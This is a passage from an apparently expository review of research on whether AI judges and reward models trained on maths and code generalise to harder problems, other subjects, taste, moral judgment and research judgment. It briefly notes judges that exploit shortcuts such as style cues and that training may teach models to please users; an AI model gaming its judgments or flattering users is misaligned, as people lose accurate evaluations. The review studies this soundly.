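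These figures all describe the final answers, which depend on the policy as well as the judge. If a policy almost never finds the right answer, even a perfect judge can rarely select it. Sun and colleagues chose this measure deliberately. They also decided against reporting a share of the gain, because models trained only on easy problems sometimes did better than models trained on every level.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, calculated the share of gain transferred for models that answer questions, with hard questions as the target. They call this share the "supervision gap recovered". Training on easy questions usually achieved 70 to 100 per cent of the gain from training on hard ones. The tests covered school science, university science, general knowledge and arithmetic word problems, and most used Meta's Llama-2-70B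 with only eight or ten worked examples in its prompt.

One of the methods Hase and colleagues used was close to training a scalar judge. It turned the model's internal state into a score for each possible answer and picked the highest, though a judge usually has to score a long response rather than a multiple-choice option. They found that their results held across training methods, although transfer was weaker when they updated the model's weights on arithmetic problems.

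The difference in difficulty between the examples and the test questions still mattered. On university science questions, examples from eighth-grade science recovered 74 per cent of the gain and examples from third-grade science 57 per cent. Even 57 per cent is a lot, because third-grade science covers almost nothing a student would need for a university exam. Hase and colleagues think the easy examples brought out knowledge the model already had. If so, easy labels would do much less for a judge that lacked that knowledge. The researchers also could not rule out that the models had already seen some of the test questions.

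Another advantage of easy questions is that people label them more accurately. When Hase and colleagues deliberately corrupted the labels, models trained on easy questions with 10 per cent of labels wrong did better on hard questions than models trained on hard questions with 20 per cent wrong. The error rate could be even higher for questions at the edge of human ability.

#### From final answers to proofs

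Shi and Jin (*Heimdall*, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a reasoning judge on mathematics problems with definite final answers. The judge read one solution at a time and earned 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Training raised its accuracy on solutions to the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, from 62.5 to 94.5 per cent. A majority vote over 64 verdicts raised this to about 97.5 per cent. The 2025 competition is a cleaner test, because Shi and Jin had used the 2024 problems to decide which version of the judge to keep. On the 2025 problems, the majority verdict was right about 96 per cent of the time.

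This result depended on removing a shortcut from the training data. Shi and Jin collected 16 solutions to each problem and dropped any problem whose solutions were all right or all wrong. With those problems included, a judge could approve every solution to a problem that looked easy and reject every solution to one that looked hard, without finding any mistakes. When they put the problems back, the judge learned less. But the filter also removes every problem the policy never solved, and people would most want a reliable judge for those.

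Heimdall was then tested on checking proofs, which were not in its training data. Human experts found that it detected most of the issues in a set of challenging proofs. This is a bigger step than moving to harder competition problems, because a proof has no final number to compare, but a smaller one than moving to the hospital plans, since a proof is either valid or not. Calculating the share of the gain that transferred would require scores on the same proofs for the untrained model and for a judge trained on proofs. A judge can also find most issues by flagging nearly everything, so its verdicts on sound proofs matter just as much.

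In Shi and Jin's examples, Heimdall sometimes checked each step in order and sometimes tested whether a result fitted the problem's conditions. Both methods might carry over to other questions. Checking each step works on proofs as well as calculations, and it might work on a legal argument. Testing a result is quick for equations and sequences, but it requires conditions precise enough to test against.

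The difficulty of solving a problem doesn't always match the difficulty of judging its solutions. Heimdall misjudged 17 of the 64 solutions to one problem that the policy solved 67 per cent of the time. Most of these experiments grade problems by how often people or models solve them, which therefore gives only a rough idea of how far a judge has to generalize.

### New questions and stronger policies

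A judge may also have to evaluate models that did not exist when it was trained. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) divided nine language models into a weak group, which solved 17 to 26 per cent of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and a strong group, which solved 42 to 50 per cent. They trained judges on pairs of solutions from one group, then tested the judges on pairs from both. Each pair contained a right and a wrong solution by the same model, so a judge could not succeed by recognising which model had written which.

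The judges learned from analyses written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Supervised fine-tuning trains the judge to imitate analyses that reached the right verdict. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses two analyses of the same pair, one with the right verdict and one with the wrong verdict, and makes the first more likely relative to the second.

Mathematics judges trained on weak models' answers scored lower on strong models' answers, but so did untrained models, which means the strong models' answers were harder to judge. Singh and colleagues conclude that judges trained this way struggle with strong models' answers, and the published accuracies let us check this while accounting for the difference in difficulty. In the table below, the target is strong models' solutions to mathematics problems that were not in the training data, and a verdict counts as correct only if the judge is right in both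 orders.

| Judge | Training method | Untrained (%) | Trained on weak models (%) | Trained on strong models (%) | Share of gain transferred |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuning | 27.8 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 0.98 |
| Ministral-8B | Fine-tuning | 29.1 | 41.9 | 43.9 | 0.87 |
| Mistral-24B | Fine-tuning | 38.0 | 46.6 | 47.7 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | 27.8 | 33.9 | 40.9 | 0.47 |
| Ministral-8B | DPO | 29.1 | 54.9 | 59.2 | 0.86 |
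| Mistral-24B | DPO | 38.0 | 65.4 | 69.7 | 0.86 |

In all but one row, training on weak models' solutions achieved more than 85 per cent of the gain. The exception seems to come from the training method, because the same Llama model achieved 87 per cent when Singh and colleagues combined fine-tuning with DPO. They recommend retraining on new answers, which is still worthwhile, but an older judge keeps most of what it learned.

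The loss was larger on new questions. The Mistral-24B judge trained with DPO on strong models' answers reached 79.1 per cent on new solutions to problems from its training data and 69.7 per cent on problems it had not seen. Since the untrained model scored about 38 per cent on both, the gain on new problems was roughly three quarters of the gain on familiar ones. Some of the difference may come from memory rather than judging skill, because a judge that remembers the answer to a problem only has to look for the solution that reaches it.

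Singh and colleagues report that fine-tuned judges generalise best to new questions, based on the fact that their accuracy usually falls least. That measure favours judges that learned little. When judging strong models' answers, the fine-tuned version of Ministral-8B was no less accurate on new problems, while the DPO version was 5.5 points less accurate. But the DPO version still judged 59.2 per cent of the new problems correctly, compared with 43.9 per cent for the fine-tuned version.

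Their test questions also exclude problems that a model always solved or always failed, because forming a pair required at least one right and one wrong solution in 20 attempts. Between 36 and 65 per cent of the mathematics problems qualified, depending on the model. Heimdall's training data also excluded problems that a model always failed.

Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, also found that a judge could be used with a stronger model than the one whose solutions it was trained on. They trained the judge on solutions by Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, then used it to decide when the larger Qwen3-32B should make further attempts at a problem. The combination scored 77 per cent on the 2025 AIME while generating three quarters as much text as a majority vote.

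### Between code and mathematics

Changing the subject tests more of what the judge has learned. In *The Peril of Preference*, Garg and Venkatesh (2025) trained Qwen3-8B judges on either code or mathematics and tested each on the other subject. The judge reads a question with a right and a wrong response, writes an analysis, and rates each response −2, −1, 1 or 2, from very confident that it is wrong to very confident that it is right. The labels come from running the programs on test cases or automatically checking the final answer in mathematics.

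The reward depends on how far the right response's rating exceeds the wrong one's. If the right response gets 2 and the wrong one gets −1, the difference is 3 and the reward is 1. If the ratings are swapped, the difference is −3 and the reward is −2. A less confident mistake, with a difference of −2, earns −1.

The usual method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt's reward with the average of several attempts. This can go wrong on a difficult pair of responses, where most attempts fail. In one example the average is −1.125, so an attempt that prefers the wrong response and earns −1 counts as +0.125, and training makes it more likely. Garg and Venkatesh found that 18 per cent of the attempts in one early batch were failures that GRPO reinforced. Their alternative, Correctness Relative Policy Optimization (CoRPO), uses zero in place of the average whenever the average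 is negative, so the same mistake counts as −1.

Judges trained on code scored 67.1 per cent on new code pairs with GRPO and 65.5 with CoRPO. On mathematics, the same judges scored 60.2 per cent with GRPO and 61.7 with CoRPO. Garg and Venkatesh argue that CoRPO learns the training subject slightly more slowly but generalises better. The differences are too small to settle this, since each amounts to two or three pairs out of the 196 code pairs or 157 mathematics pairs tested. Transfer in the other direction looks much weaker, since judges trained on mathematics scored only about 47 per cent on code.

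The tables don't include a score for the untrained Qwen3-8B, so the share of the gain that transferred is unknown. Training on code would have added about 20 points on mathematics if the untrained model scored 40 per cent, but only two to four if it scored 58.

In *Calibrated Reasoning*, Garg and colleagues used the same model, Qwen3-8B, for a similar rating task and found that it tended to rate everything highly before training. A judge that gives both responses the top rating has not picked either, even if its analysis mentions a mistake in one of them. So the model's own score before training may well have been low, and some of the improvement on mathematics could come from learning to use the whole scale. That habit would carry over to any subject without making the judge better at finding mistakes.

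Another result suggests that these judges learned a quite narrow skill, even within programming. Their training pairs nearly always had one right program and one wrong one. In a separate test, Garg and Venkatesh showed them pairs in which both programs were wrong, and counted a pair as passed if the judge got it right in at least one of 16 attempts. The GRPO judge passed 50 per cent of these pairs and the CoRPO judge 56 per cent, compared with 90 and 96 per cent of pairs in which both programs were right.

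This failure follows from the reward, which mostly depended on the difference between the ratings. A judge could earn the full reward without learning when to reject both responses. *Calibrated Reasoning* rewards each rating separately. On its scale from 0 to 10, a rating of 10 earns log 0.9 (−0.11) if the response is right and log 0.1 (−2.30) if it is wrong. A judge that gives two wrong answers high ratings is therefore penalised for both, and Garg and colleagues report that their judge became much better at recognising such pairs. This matters for open-ended questions because both responses may be bad, as when a policy proposes two poor hospital plans.

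### Mathematics judges in law and history

Code and mathematics both involve exact steps, and one mistake can make the whole answer wrong. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested mathematics-trained judges on multiple-choice questions with known answers in fourteen university subjects. A small Llama model wrote 16 solutions to each question, and the judge scored every step. Each solution's weight in the vote was its lowest step score.

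The results for Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM, one of the best open judges of mathematical steps at the time, were as follows.

| Subject | Majority vote (%) | Vote weighted by the judge (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematics | 62.40 | 67.20 | 4.80 |
| Physics | 58.53 | 61.47 | 2.94 |
| Chemistry | 58.67 | 60.67 | 2.00 |
| Psychology | 61.60 | 62.27 | 0.67 |
| Law | 35.93 | 36.28 | 0.35 |
| Philosophy | 44.83 | 45.17 | 0.34 |
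| Biology | 75.38 | 75.69 | 0.31 |
| History | 49.20 | 49.40 | 0.20 |

The judge helped in subjects that use mathematics but hardly at all in others. With about 150 questions per subject, the gain was seven more correct answers in mathematics and about half an answer in law. Math-Shepherd, a second mathematics judge, had a similar pattern, gaining 3.34 points in physics but losing 0.13 in both psychology and philosophy. It did somewhat better in law, gaining 1.31 points.

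The results in VersaPRM make it unlikely that a judge would fail in law because there was nothing to gain, as could happen if the policy almost never produced the right answer. Zeng and colleagues took a mathematics judge and trained it further on solutions from all fourteen subjects. In their main comparison for law, the new judge beat majority voting by 7.9 points, while Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM, a mathematics judge, beat it by 1.3. (The 0.35 in the table comes from a separate set of results in the same paper.) If majority voting stands in for an untrained judge, the mathematics judge achieved about a sixth of the available gain.

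This share is approximate, because an untrained judge might do better or worse than a majority vote. The test is also harder than one where the judge chooses between two responses. A majority vote already removes many careless errors, so the judge has to catch mistakes that most of the solutions share. This may partly explain why the result looks so much worse than the transfer from Python programming to US history in GENIES.

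VersaPRM's training data included legal questions with known answers, so its success in law was not transfer from mathematics. A larger Llama model labelled the solution steps while looking at the reference answer. In a manual check, Zeng and colleagues agreed with 83 per cent of the solutions it marked as fully correct and 70 per cent of those it marked as containing an error. When they removed both the reference answer and the instructions that defined a good step, agreement on the solutions marked correct fell to 7 per cent. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two changes, but Zeng and colleagues consider both important. For a question without a known answer, a developer could supply only the instructions.

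### How the training method affects transfer

Judges trained on the same labels can differ widely in how well they handle a new task. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) at Meta trained image judges on six tasks together, including deciding whether a picture was unsafe and whether it matched a description. Every training case had one image and a yes-or-no label from human annotators. The researchers then gave the judges a new format, choosing the better of two images, but the subject was still safety or matching.

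They report macro-F1, a score out of 100 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and weights the two possible verdicts equally.

| Task | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Safety, one image (training format) | 72.8 | 89.5 | 85.2 |
| Safety, two images (new format) | 73.1 | 49.4 | 82.2 |
| Matching a description, two images (new format) | 59.4 | 55.8 | 60.6 |

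On safety, the fine-tuned judge scored highest in the format it was trained on. In the new format it scored lowest, 24 points below the model it was trained from. The judge trained by reinforcement learning kept most of its improvement in the new format. Wu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes a judge memorise the format, while reinforcement learning makes it learn what safety means.

The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weaker. Reinforcement learning gained only 1.2 points over the untrained model on matching descriptions. The two judges also differed in more than their training method. The reinforcement-trained judge wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, while the fine-tuned one had learned to produce the label directly. Writing out the reasoning may have helped the first judge detect that the question had changed.

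It is also unclear what the fine-tuned judge had lost. Its score of 49.4 is about what guessing would give if the two verdicts were equally common. The judge might still have recognised an unsafe picture but been unable to express a choice between two. Showing it each image separately, in the format it knew, and comparing the answers would test this. If that restored its accuracy, its knowledge would have transferred and the low score would be due only to the change in format.

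Huang and colleagues (2024) found a related weakness in judges of text in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*. Fine-tuned judges could beat GPT-4 on test data similar to their training data, but they generalised less well and adapted less easily to other kinds of evaluation. Huang and colleagues describe such a judge as a task-specific classifier, because it has learned to sort one kind of input into a few categories and no longer works as a general evaluator that can follow new instructions.

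Fine-tuning is not always this destructive. Singh and colleagues' fine-tuned judges stayed well above the untrained models on new mathematics problems and on answers from stronger policies. But those judges imitated full analyses instead of bare labels, and the format never changed. Fine-tuning also taught them less than DPO did. On new problems with strong models' answers, the Mistral-24B judge gained 9.7 points from fine-tuning and 31.7 from DPO. DPO and reinforcement learning both use wrong verdicts as well as right ones, which may help a judge learn the difference between them. Singh and colleagues did not train any judges by reinforcement learning, so their experiment cannot show whether it would have done better than DPO.

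### Calibration training in people

Psychologists studied a similar question in people long before language models existed. A person is well calibrated if 70 per cent of the answers they give with 70 per cent confidence are right, and likewise at other levels of confidence. Anyone with a list of questions and the correct answers can measure this and tell the person how they did.

In *Training for Calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 practice sessions, each with 200 probability judgments followed by detailed feedback. People's calibration improved considerably, but nearly all the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. The training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment cut the training to three sessions and found the same pattern.

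Such rapid learning suggests that people mainly changed how they used the probability scale, much as Qwen3-8B had to stop giving everything a high score. This correction, though simple, did not work everywhere. Even where calibration does carry over, it is only part of what a judge needs. Someone who knew no law could be perfectly calibrated on legal questions with two equally likely answers by saying "50 per cent" every time.

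## Transfer from correctness to taste, moral judgment and research judgment

In nearly every test so far, a wrong verdict could be shown to be wrong. Nobody can do this for taste or ethics, so benchmarks in these areas compare a judge's verdicts with people's opinions. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the two standards differ. Two responses answer a question about how long 20 shirts take to dry in the sun if five take four hours. Both say 16 hours, but the correct answer is four, because the shirts dry side by side. Neither response is better by the standard of correctness, but one of three AI evaluators preferred the second because it was clearer.

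### What counts as a right verdict

The most common standard is human preference. People see two responses and say which they prefer, and a judge counts as right when it picks the same one. High agreement shows that the judge can predict what people like, but not that the preferred response is better. Low agreement is also hard to interpret, because no judge can match every vote when people are divided. A score of 65 per cent could be close to the best possible or far from it.

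Other benchmarks rely on experts, who spend longer on each case and can explain their ratings. A judge that agrees with them has matched a considered opinion, but often that of very few people. Experts may also use a rubric, which splits the verdict into criteria such as whether a critique is clear or its claims are true. Narrow criteria can be easier to rate than overall quality, but somebody still has to decide how much each one counts.

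These standards make it harder to tell whether a judge has improved. A judge trained on mathematics has got worse if it starts to disagree with a mathematics label, but if it starts to disagree with a popular vote, it may have become less impressed by confident writing. The votes alone can't show whether that is an improvement.

### Domain bias in reward models

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, compared several judge designs across these standards. The researchers, at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, built every judge from Google's Gemma-2-27B and trained it on both mathematics solutions checked against known answers and several large collections of human preference labels. The comparison therefore shows how a judge's design matters but doesn't isolate what the verifiable questions contributed.

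The judges differ in how much their verdicts depend on written analysis. Two are scalar. BTRM, trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, scores each response separately, and PairRM outputs one number for a pair. CLoud writes a critique before producing its score. The other two generate the whole verdict as text. LLM-as-a-Judge names the better response, while DeepSeek-GRM writes principles and a critique, then scores each response from 1 to 10.

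The table shows the percentage of pairs each judge got right. The correctness pairs come from verifiable questions, and the public votes come from a crowdsourced collection. The last two columns use preference labels about helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Judge | Correctness | Public votes | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BTRM | 66.7 | 68.3 | 83.0 | 51.0 |
| PairRM | 64.8 | 65.8 | 83.3 | 55.5 |
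| CLoud | 62.4 | 67.1 | 81.1 | 66.1 |
| LLM-as-a-Judge | 58.8 | 64.2 | 78.5 | 73.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 59.8 | 64.7 | 80.5 | 76.1 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that scalar judges have a domain bias: they do better on verifiable questions and fail on others. The scores support a narrower conclusion. The scalar judges also did slightly better than DeepSeek-GRM on public votes and helpfulness, neither of which has ground truth. They failed on harmlessness, where BTRM did about as well as a coin flip. On the safety section of another benchmark, RewardBench, one scalar judge scored 52.3 per cent and the other 75.7, compared with 88.0 for DeepSeek-GRM. (The published averages suggest that the paper swapped the two scalar judges' results in one of its tables.)

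The scalar judges may have learned to prefer full, useful answers, which would lead them to favour a response that complies with a dangerous request, but the paper does not test this explanation. The difference may also arise because the judges with written verdicts were trained on more than a million general instruction examples that the scalar judges were apparently not trained on. Removing those examples from an early version of DeepSeek-GRM lowered its average on the helpfulness and harmlessness benchmark from 67.0 to 63.2 per cent. That was still above BTRM's 57.9, so the extra data probably explains only part of the difference.

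More than half of BTRM's lead over DeepSeek-GRM on verifiable questions came from programming. BTRM picked the correct program 68.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50.1 per cent for DeepSeek-GRM, even though DeepSeek-GRM's written critiques could in principle have traced what each program did. Liu and colleagues suggest that scalar judges pick up hidden features of the questions and responses, while a judge that writes an analysis needs stronger reasoning to check the responses. If those features are shortcuts, a high score on verifiable questions would be a poor reason to trust the same judge on other kinds of question.

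Public models had uneven scores too. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a scalar judge, had the highest score of the models compared on RewardBench, 94.1 per cent, but the lowest on public votes, 56.6 per cent.

DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek trained to reason at length, was also uneven. On a sample of 300 RewardBench cases, it scored 95.6 per cent on reasoning, which covers mathematics and code, but 73.3 on safety. DeepSeek-GRM scored 83.8 on the full reasoning section and 88.0 on the full safety section. R1's strength in judging mathematics didn't bring equal strength in judging safety. But the two models differ in size and in almost everything about their training, so the comparison doesn't show how training on verifiable questions affected R1's judgment of safety.

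### Written principles and reference answers

For the hospital plans, DeepSeek-GRM might write the principles that patients must be able to reach emergency care and that the budget must add up, then criticise each plan against them. Liu and colleagues first trained the judge to imitate analyses that reached the labelled verdict. They then used reinforcement learning and based the reward only on whether its verdict matched the label, so training favoured whichever principles led to a match.

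DeepSeek-GRM judged somewhat better when it wrote principles. Without them, it lost 4.0 points on RewardBench, 1.9 on public votes, 1.6 on correctness, and 1.9 on the helpfulness and harmlessness benchmark. The benefit was about as large for verifiable questions as for most others. Even without principles, the judge averaged 67.1 per cent on helpfulness and harmlessness, well above the scalar judges.

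The quality of the principles matters. Before any training as a judge, Gemma-2-27B got 59.1 per cent of difficult chat pairs right. Its accuracy rose to 64.0 per cent with principles it wrote itself and to 68.0 per cent with a selected set written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. However, the researchers selected GPT-4o's principles that had led it to the labelled verdict on the same pairs, so those principles may have contained hints about the answers.

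A later test avoided this problem by giving GPT-4o principles written by the trained DeepSeek-GRM. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.1 to 78.1 per cent on difficult chat and from 56.0 to 58.3 per cent on following instructions. Unselected principles that GPT-4o wrote itself had not helped on either task. So training as a judge seems to have taught DeepSeek-GRM something about choosing criteria that another model could use, though the gain was small.

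A judge that writes its analysis can also try several times, with different principles each time. Adding up the marks from 32 attempts raised DeepSeek-GRM's average over the four benchmarks from 69.9 to 71.0 per cent. The researchers then trained a scalar model to predict which attempts had reached the right verdict. Counting only the half that this model scored highest raised the average to 72.8 per cent.

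Relying more heavily on that scalar model brought back some of the domain bias. Keeping only the attempt it scored highest out of 32 raised accuracy on correctness to 65.2 per cent, from 60.4 for a plain vote, but lowered accuracy on helpfulness and harmlessness from 69.7 to 65.2. Keeping half the attempts gave 63.2 per cent on correctness and 70.3 on helpfulness and harmlessness. A model that checks other judges can thus have its own domain bias, and a developer who tested only on verifiable questions would choose the setting that did worst on helpfulness and harmlessness.

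#### What a reference answer adds

By far the largest improvement came from giving the judge a correct reference answer, which raised DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy on correctness from 59.8 to 91.6 per cent.

| Type of question | Without reference (%) | With reference (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exam knowledge | 64.8 | 98.2 |
| Competition mathematics | 68.8 | 97.5 |
| Graduate science | 55.6 | 99.8 |
| Short programs | 50.1 | 86.6 |
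| Following instructions | 59.8 | 75.9 |

The judge could evidently compare a response with a reference answer, but it usually did not know the answer itself. In graduate science, giving it the reference raised its accuracy from little better than guessing to almost perfect, without any change to its weights. High accuracy with a reference is therefore weak evidence of the skill needed for unverifiable questions, where the judge has nothing to compare with.

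The reference helped least with following instructions, probably because many different responses can satisfy the same instruction. If the instruction is to write a poem without the letter "e", seeing one acceptable poem does little to help a judge decide whether another is acceptable. Taste and policy are more like this case than like graduate science. Even if experts wrote a model plan for merging the hospitals, a very different plan might be just as good.

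### Removing mathematics from the training data

One experiment in the same paper comes closer to isolating the effect of verifiable questions. Liu and colleagues retrained the 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM judge and a 16-billion-parameter one without any data from MATH, a collection of competition problems, then tested both on RewardBench.

| Section | 27B without MATH (%) | 27B with MATH (%) | 16B without MATH (%) | 16B with MATH (%) |
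|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chat | 96.1 | 94.1 | 95.0 | 90.8 |
| Difficult chat | 70.4 | 78.3 | 63.4 | 74.3 |
| Safety | 85.3 | 88.0 | 76.9 | 84.7 |
| Reasoning | 82.5 | 83.8 | 74.3 | 81.8 |

Adding mathematics data helped in three of the four sections, but both judges got worse at ordinary chat. Surprisingly, it helped most with difficult chat, by 7.9 and 10.9 points, rather than with reasoning, the section closest to the added data.

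Training on labels from mathematics may have led the judges to give less weight to style and more to whether a response does what the question requires. This could explain the results for both chat sections. The judges would improve on the many difficult pairs in which an attractive response fails to follow the instruction. They might also agree less with people's choices in ordinary chat, where style often decides between two adequate responses. But the paper gives no margins of error, and this explanation would need its own test.

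If the explanation is right, the judges mainly carried over their attention to correctness. Even in a conversation, whether a response obeys an instruction often has a fairly definite answer. Safety judgments improved by 2.7 points for the larger judge and 7.8 for the smaller one. This improvement is more interesting for oversight, because judging which requests a model should refuse involves a standard that people have chosen.

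The researchers trained no judge on mathematics alone, so the experiment does not measure what share of the gain transfers. It shows what mathematics adds for a judge also trained on large amounts of preference data. The mathematics may have helped the judges apply standards they learned from the other labels. Removing it also left less training data. Replacing it instead with an equal number of preference pairs would show whether the mathematics itself helped.

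Developers usually have some preference labels as well as mathematics problems, as J1's did, so the experiment resembles how they would train a real judge. It supports adding verifiable questions to preference data more than training on verifiable questions alone. The researchers had to penalise the judge strongly for drifting from its starting point during reinforcement learning. With a weaker penalty, its accuracy collapsed on a few parts of the benchmarks, including chat and harmlessness.

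### Gaps between trained judges, and what target samples add

Judging skill can also fail to transfer from preferences to correctness. Qian and colleagues, at Amazon, compared trained judges on RewardBench and on JudgeBench, a set of 620 difficult pairs about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Self-Taught-Eval-70B scored 90.5 per cent on RewardBench, six points more than Meta's general model Llama-3.3-70B, but both scored 63.1 on JudgeBench. A smaller scalar judge, ArmoRM-8B, scored 88.4 on RewardBench and only 55.8 on JudgeBench.

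These figures come from finished models that learned from different data, so we can't tell from them which training caused which gap. They do show that a model's score on one benchmark is a poor guide to its score on another, even when both include mathematics and code.

The researchers built their own judge, JudgePanel, from conversations in which people had voted for one of two responses. Several strong models first discussed each pair, as in the example about the shirts, and the researchers kept the discussions whose verdict matched the human vote. They then trained Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, to write a whole discussion by itself, with several speakers and a final verdict. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts, the format of the discussion, and changes of mind that led to the right answer.

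JudgePanel scored 74.5 per cent on JudgeBench and 91.3 per cent on RewardBench, the best results among the judges compared. The JudgeBench score could reflect strong transfer from preferences to correctness, since most of the benchmark's verifiable questions are very unlike casual conversation. But much of it could also come from Qwen3-14B's existing ability in mathematics and code. The model was already a capable reasoner, and the comparison omits its score before training as a judge.

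The researchers then adapted JudgePanel to each benchmark using 200 to 500 labelled examples from related datasets. For a hospital board, the equivalent would be a few hundred past plans that trusted administrators had compared.

| Benchmark | Before adaptation (%) | After adaptation (%) | Share of errors removed (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| JudgeBench | 74.45 | 77.93 | 14 |
| RewardBench | 91.33 | 93.33 | 23 |
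| RM-Bench, subtle differences in content | 87.54 | 89.99 | 20 |
| PPE, public votes | 45.61 | 46.69 | 2 |

A few hundred target examples helped least on the benchmark based on public votes. This is discouraging for questions of taste, where target labels are supposed to provide information that correctness labels lack. The votes may be too inconsistent for a judge to predict much better, or a few hundred examples may be too few to learn what a varied public likes. In GENIES, a handful of target examples could completely change a judge's verdicts, but those targets had clear rules that a judge could learn from the examples.

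The low scores on public votes also depend on how the researchers ran the test. They report 38.3 per cent for DeepSeek-GRM on this benchmark, while DeepSeek's paper reports 64.7. JudgePanel can declare a tie, which would make a correct verdict by chance less likely, though the two papers may differ in other ways. Comparing scores before and after adaptation is safer because both come from the same test.

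### Judging philosophical arguments

Philosophy is useful for testing moral judgment because experts can often evaluate an argument without agreeing on its conclusion. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of utilitarianism, the view that the best action is the one with the best total consequences for everyone. Philosophers have not settled whether it is true, but they can agree that an objection about infinite populations matters little if the defender has limited the theory to finite ones. A judge could help with such questions by identifying good objections, even if nobody could check its verdict on utilitarianism itself.

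The dataset, called LMCA, contains 951 critiques of 442 positions in ethics, philosophy of mind, politics, AI safety and other subjects. Experts gave each critique an overall rating and also scored it on a rubric, whose criteria included how central the issue was to the position, how strongly the critique attacked it and whether its claims were correct.

One position is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and the second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique an overall rating of 0.05 or less out of 1, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. According to another critique, the moral assumption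 is in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do. The experts rated this critique at least 0.95.

Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave the bad critique 0.9 for strength and a perfect score for correctness. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a fairly typical failure, in which a model reached a wrong conclusion without much thought. Adding worked examples to the prompt led models to reason more carefully and avoid some of these mistakes.

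Such a mistake resembles an error in a proof, and training on mathematics might help a judge catch it. Deciding how much an objection matters is different. Four experts rated a critique of approval voting, which lets people vote for as many candidates as they like. They agreed almost completely that its claims were correct, but their ratings of its strength ranged from 0.55 to 0.94. Their overall ratings were closer, from 0.27 to 0.35. Testing a mathematics-trained judge on each criterion separately could show whether its gains were limited to the correctness of claims.

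#### Measuring agreement with experts

One of the dataset's measures penalises a judge for putting two critiques in the wrong order, in proportion to the difference between their expert ratings. Suppose an expert rates three critiques of the same position 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1. If a judge reverses the first two and gets the other two comparisons right, its error is (1.0 − 0.6) / 3 = 0.13. If it reverses only the last two, its error is (0.6 − 0.1) / 3 = 0.17.

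This is more informative than counting every disagreement equally, but it still measures closeness to a small group's views. One researcher, Emery Cooper, supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings. Experts who disagreed sharply discussed their reasons and could add a revised rating. Cooper also checked the cases where she disagreed most with the strongest AI judges. This probably caught some mistakes, but it could also have moved the labels slightly towards the judges' opinions.

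The dataset also has shortcuts. Critiques written by models are disproportionately weak, and long critiques written by the researchers are almost always strong, so Cooper and colleagues suspect that a judge could score well by recognising these styles.

When the researchers tested general models with a simple prompt, stronger models tended to do better, but letting the models think before answering typically didn't help. That is a reason to doubt transfer from RLVR, which has greatly improved long reasoning in mathematics and code. If the habit of careful checking carried over, we would expect extra thinking to help with philosophical arguments too.

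The evidence is indirect, though. RLVR could improve a model's judgment in ways that also appear when it answers immediately. And stronger models' better scores could come entirely from their broader initial training. Cooper and colleagues note that other training could even make a capable model a worse judge, for example by teaching it to please users or discouraging it from questioning widely accepted ideas. Their results compare finished models, so they cannot separate these influences.

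### METR's tests of research judgment

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's update of 20 November 2026 on abilities that could speed up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave models tasks with automatic checks and also had them score philosophical arguments and design new evaluations of AI systems.

People still did better than the models on the argument-scoring test, which was probably LMCA. METR (2026) had already used LMCA in September to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. If the test was LMCA, the weakness in the 2025 results remains, even though models have since become far better at mathematics and programming. The newer models may still have improved at judging arguments.

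METR's researchers scored the evaluation designs. They rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Newsroom America also reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, which is hard to reconcile with the newer models' rating unless a design can pass the bar without being useful.

Designing an evaluation requires some of the judgment that oversight needs. A researcher has to decide which ability matters, what would count as evidence of it and how a model might pass without having it. But in this test the models acted as policies, producing designs that people judged. A model might recognise a good evaluation that it could not design, or design a good one without being able to explain why it was better than another. The argument-scoring task tests judging more directly.

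The improvement over the year is evidence that performance on a hard-to-check research task can rise along with performance on verifiable ones. But developers changed the models' general training, preference data and reasoning methods over the same period, so the improvement can't be attributed to correctness labels.

OpenAI found a similar gap, according to Newsroom America. Its models did worse on real tasks its employees assigned than on METR's original tasks, which were both easier and more verifiable. The gap could therefore reflect difficulty, the lack of an automatic check, or both. To separate them, researchers would need tasks that take skilled people equally long but differ in how easy the results are to check. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

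## Planting known flaws to make training cases for open-ended questions

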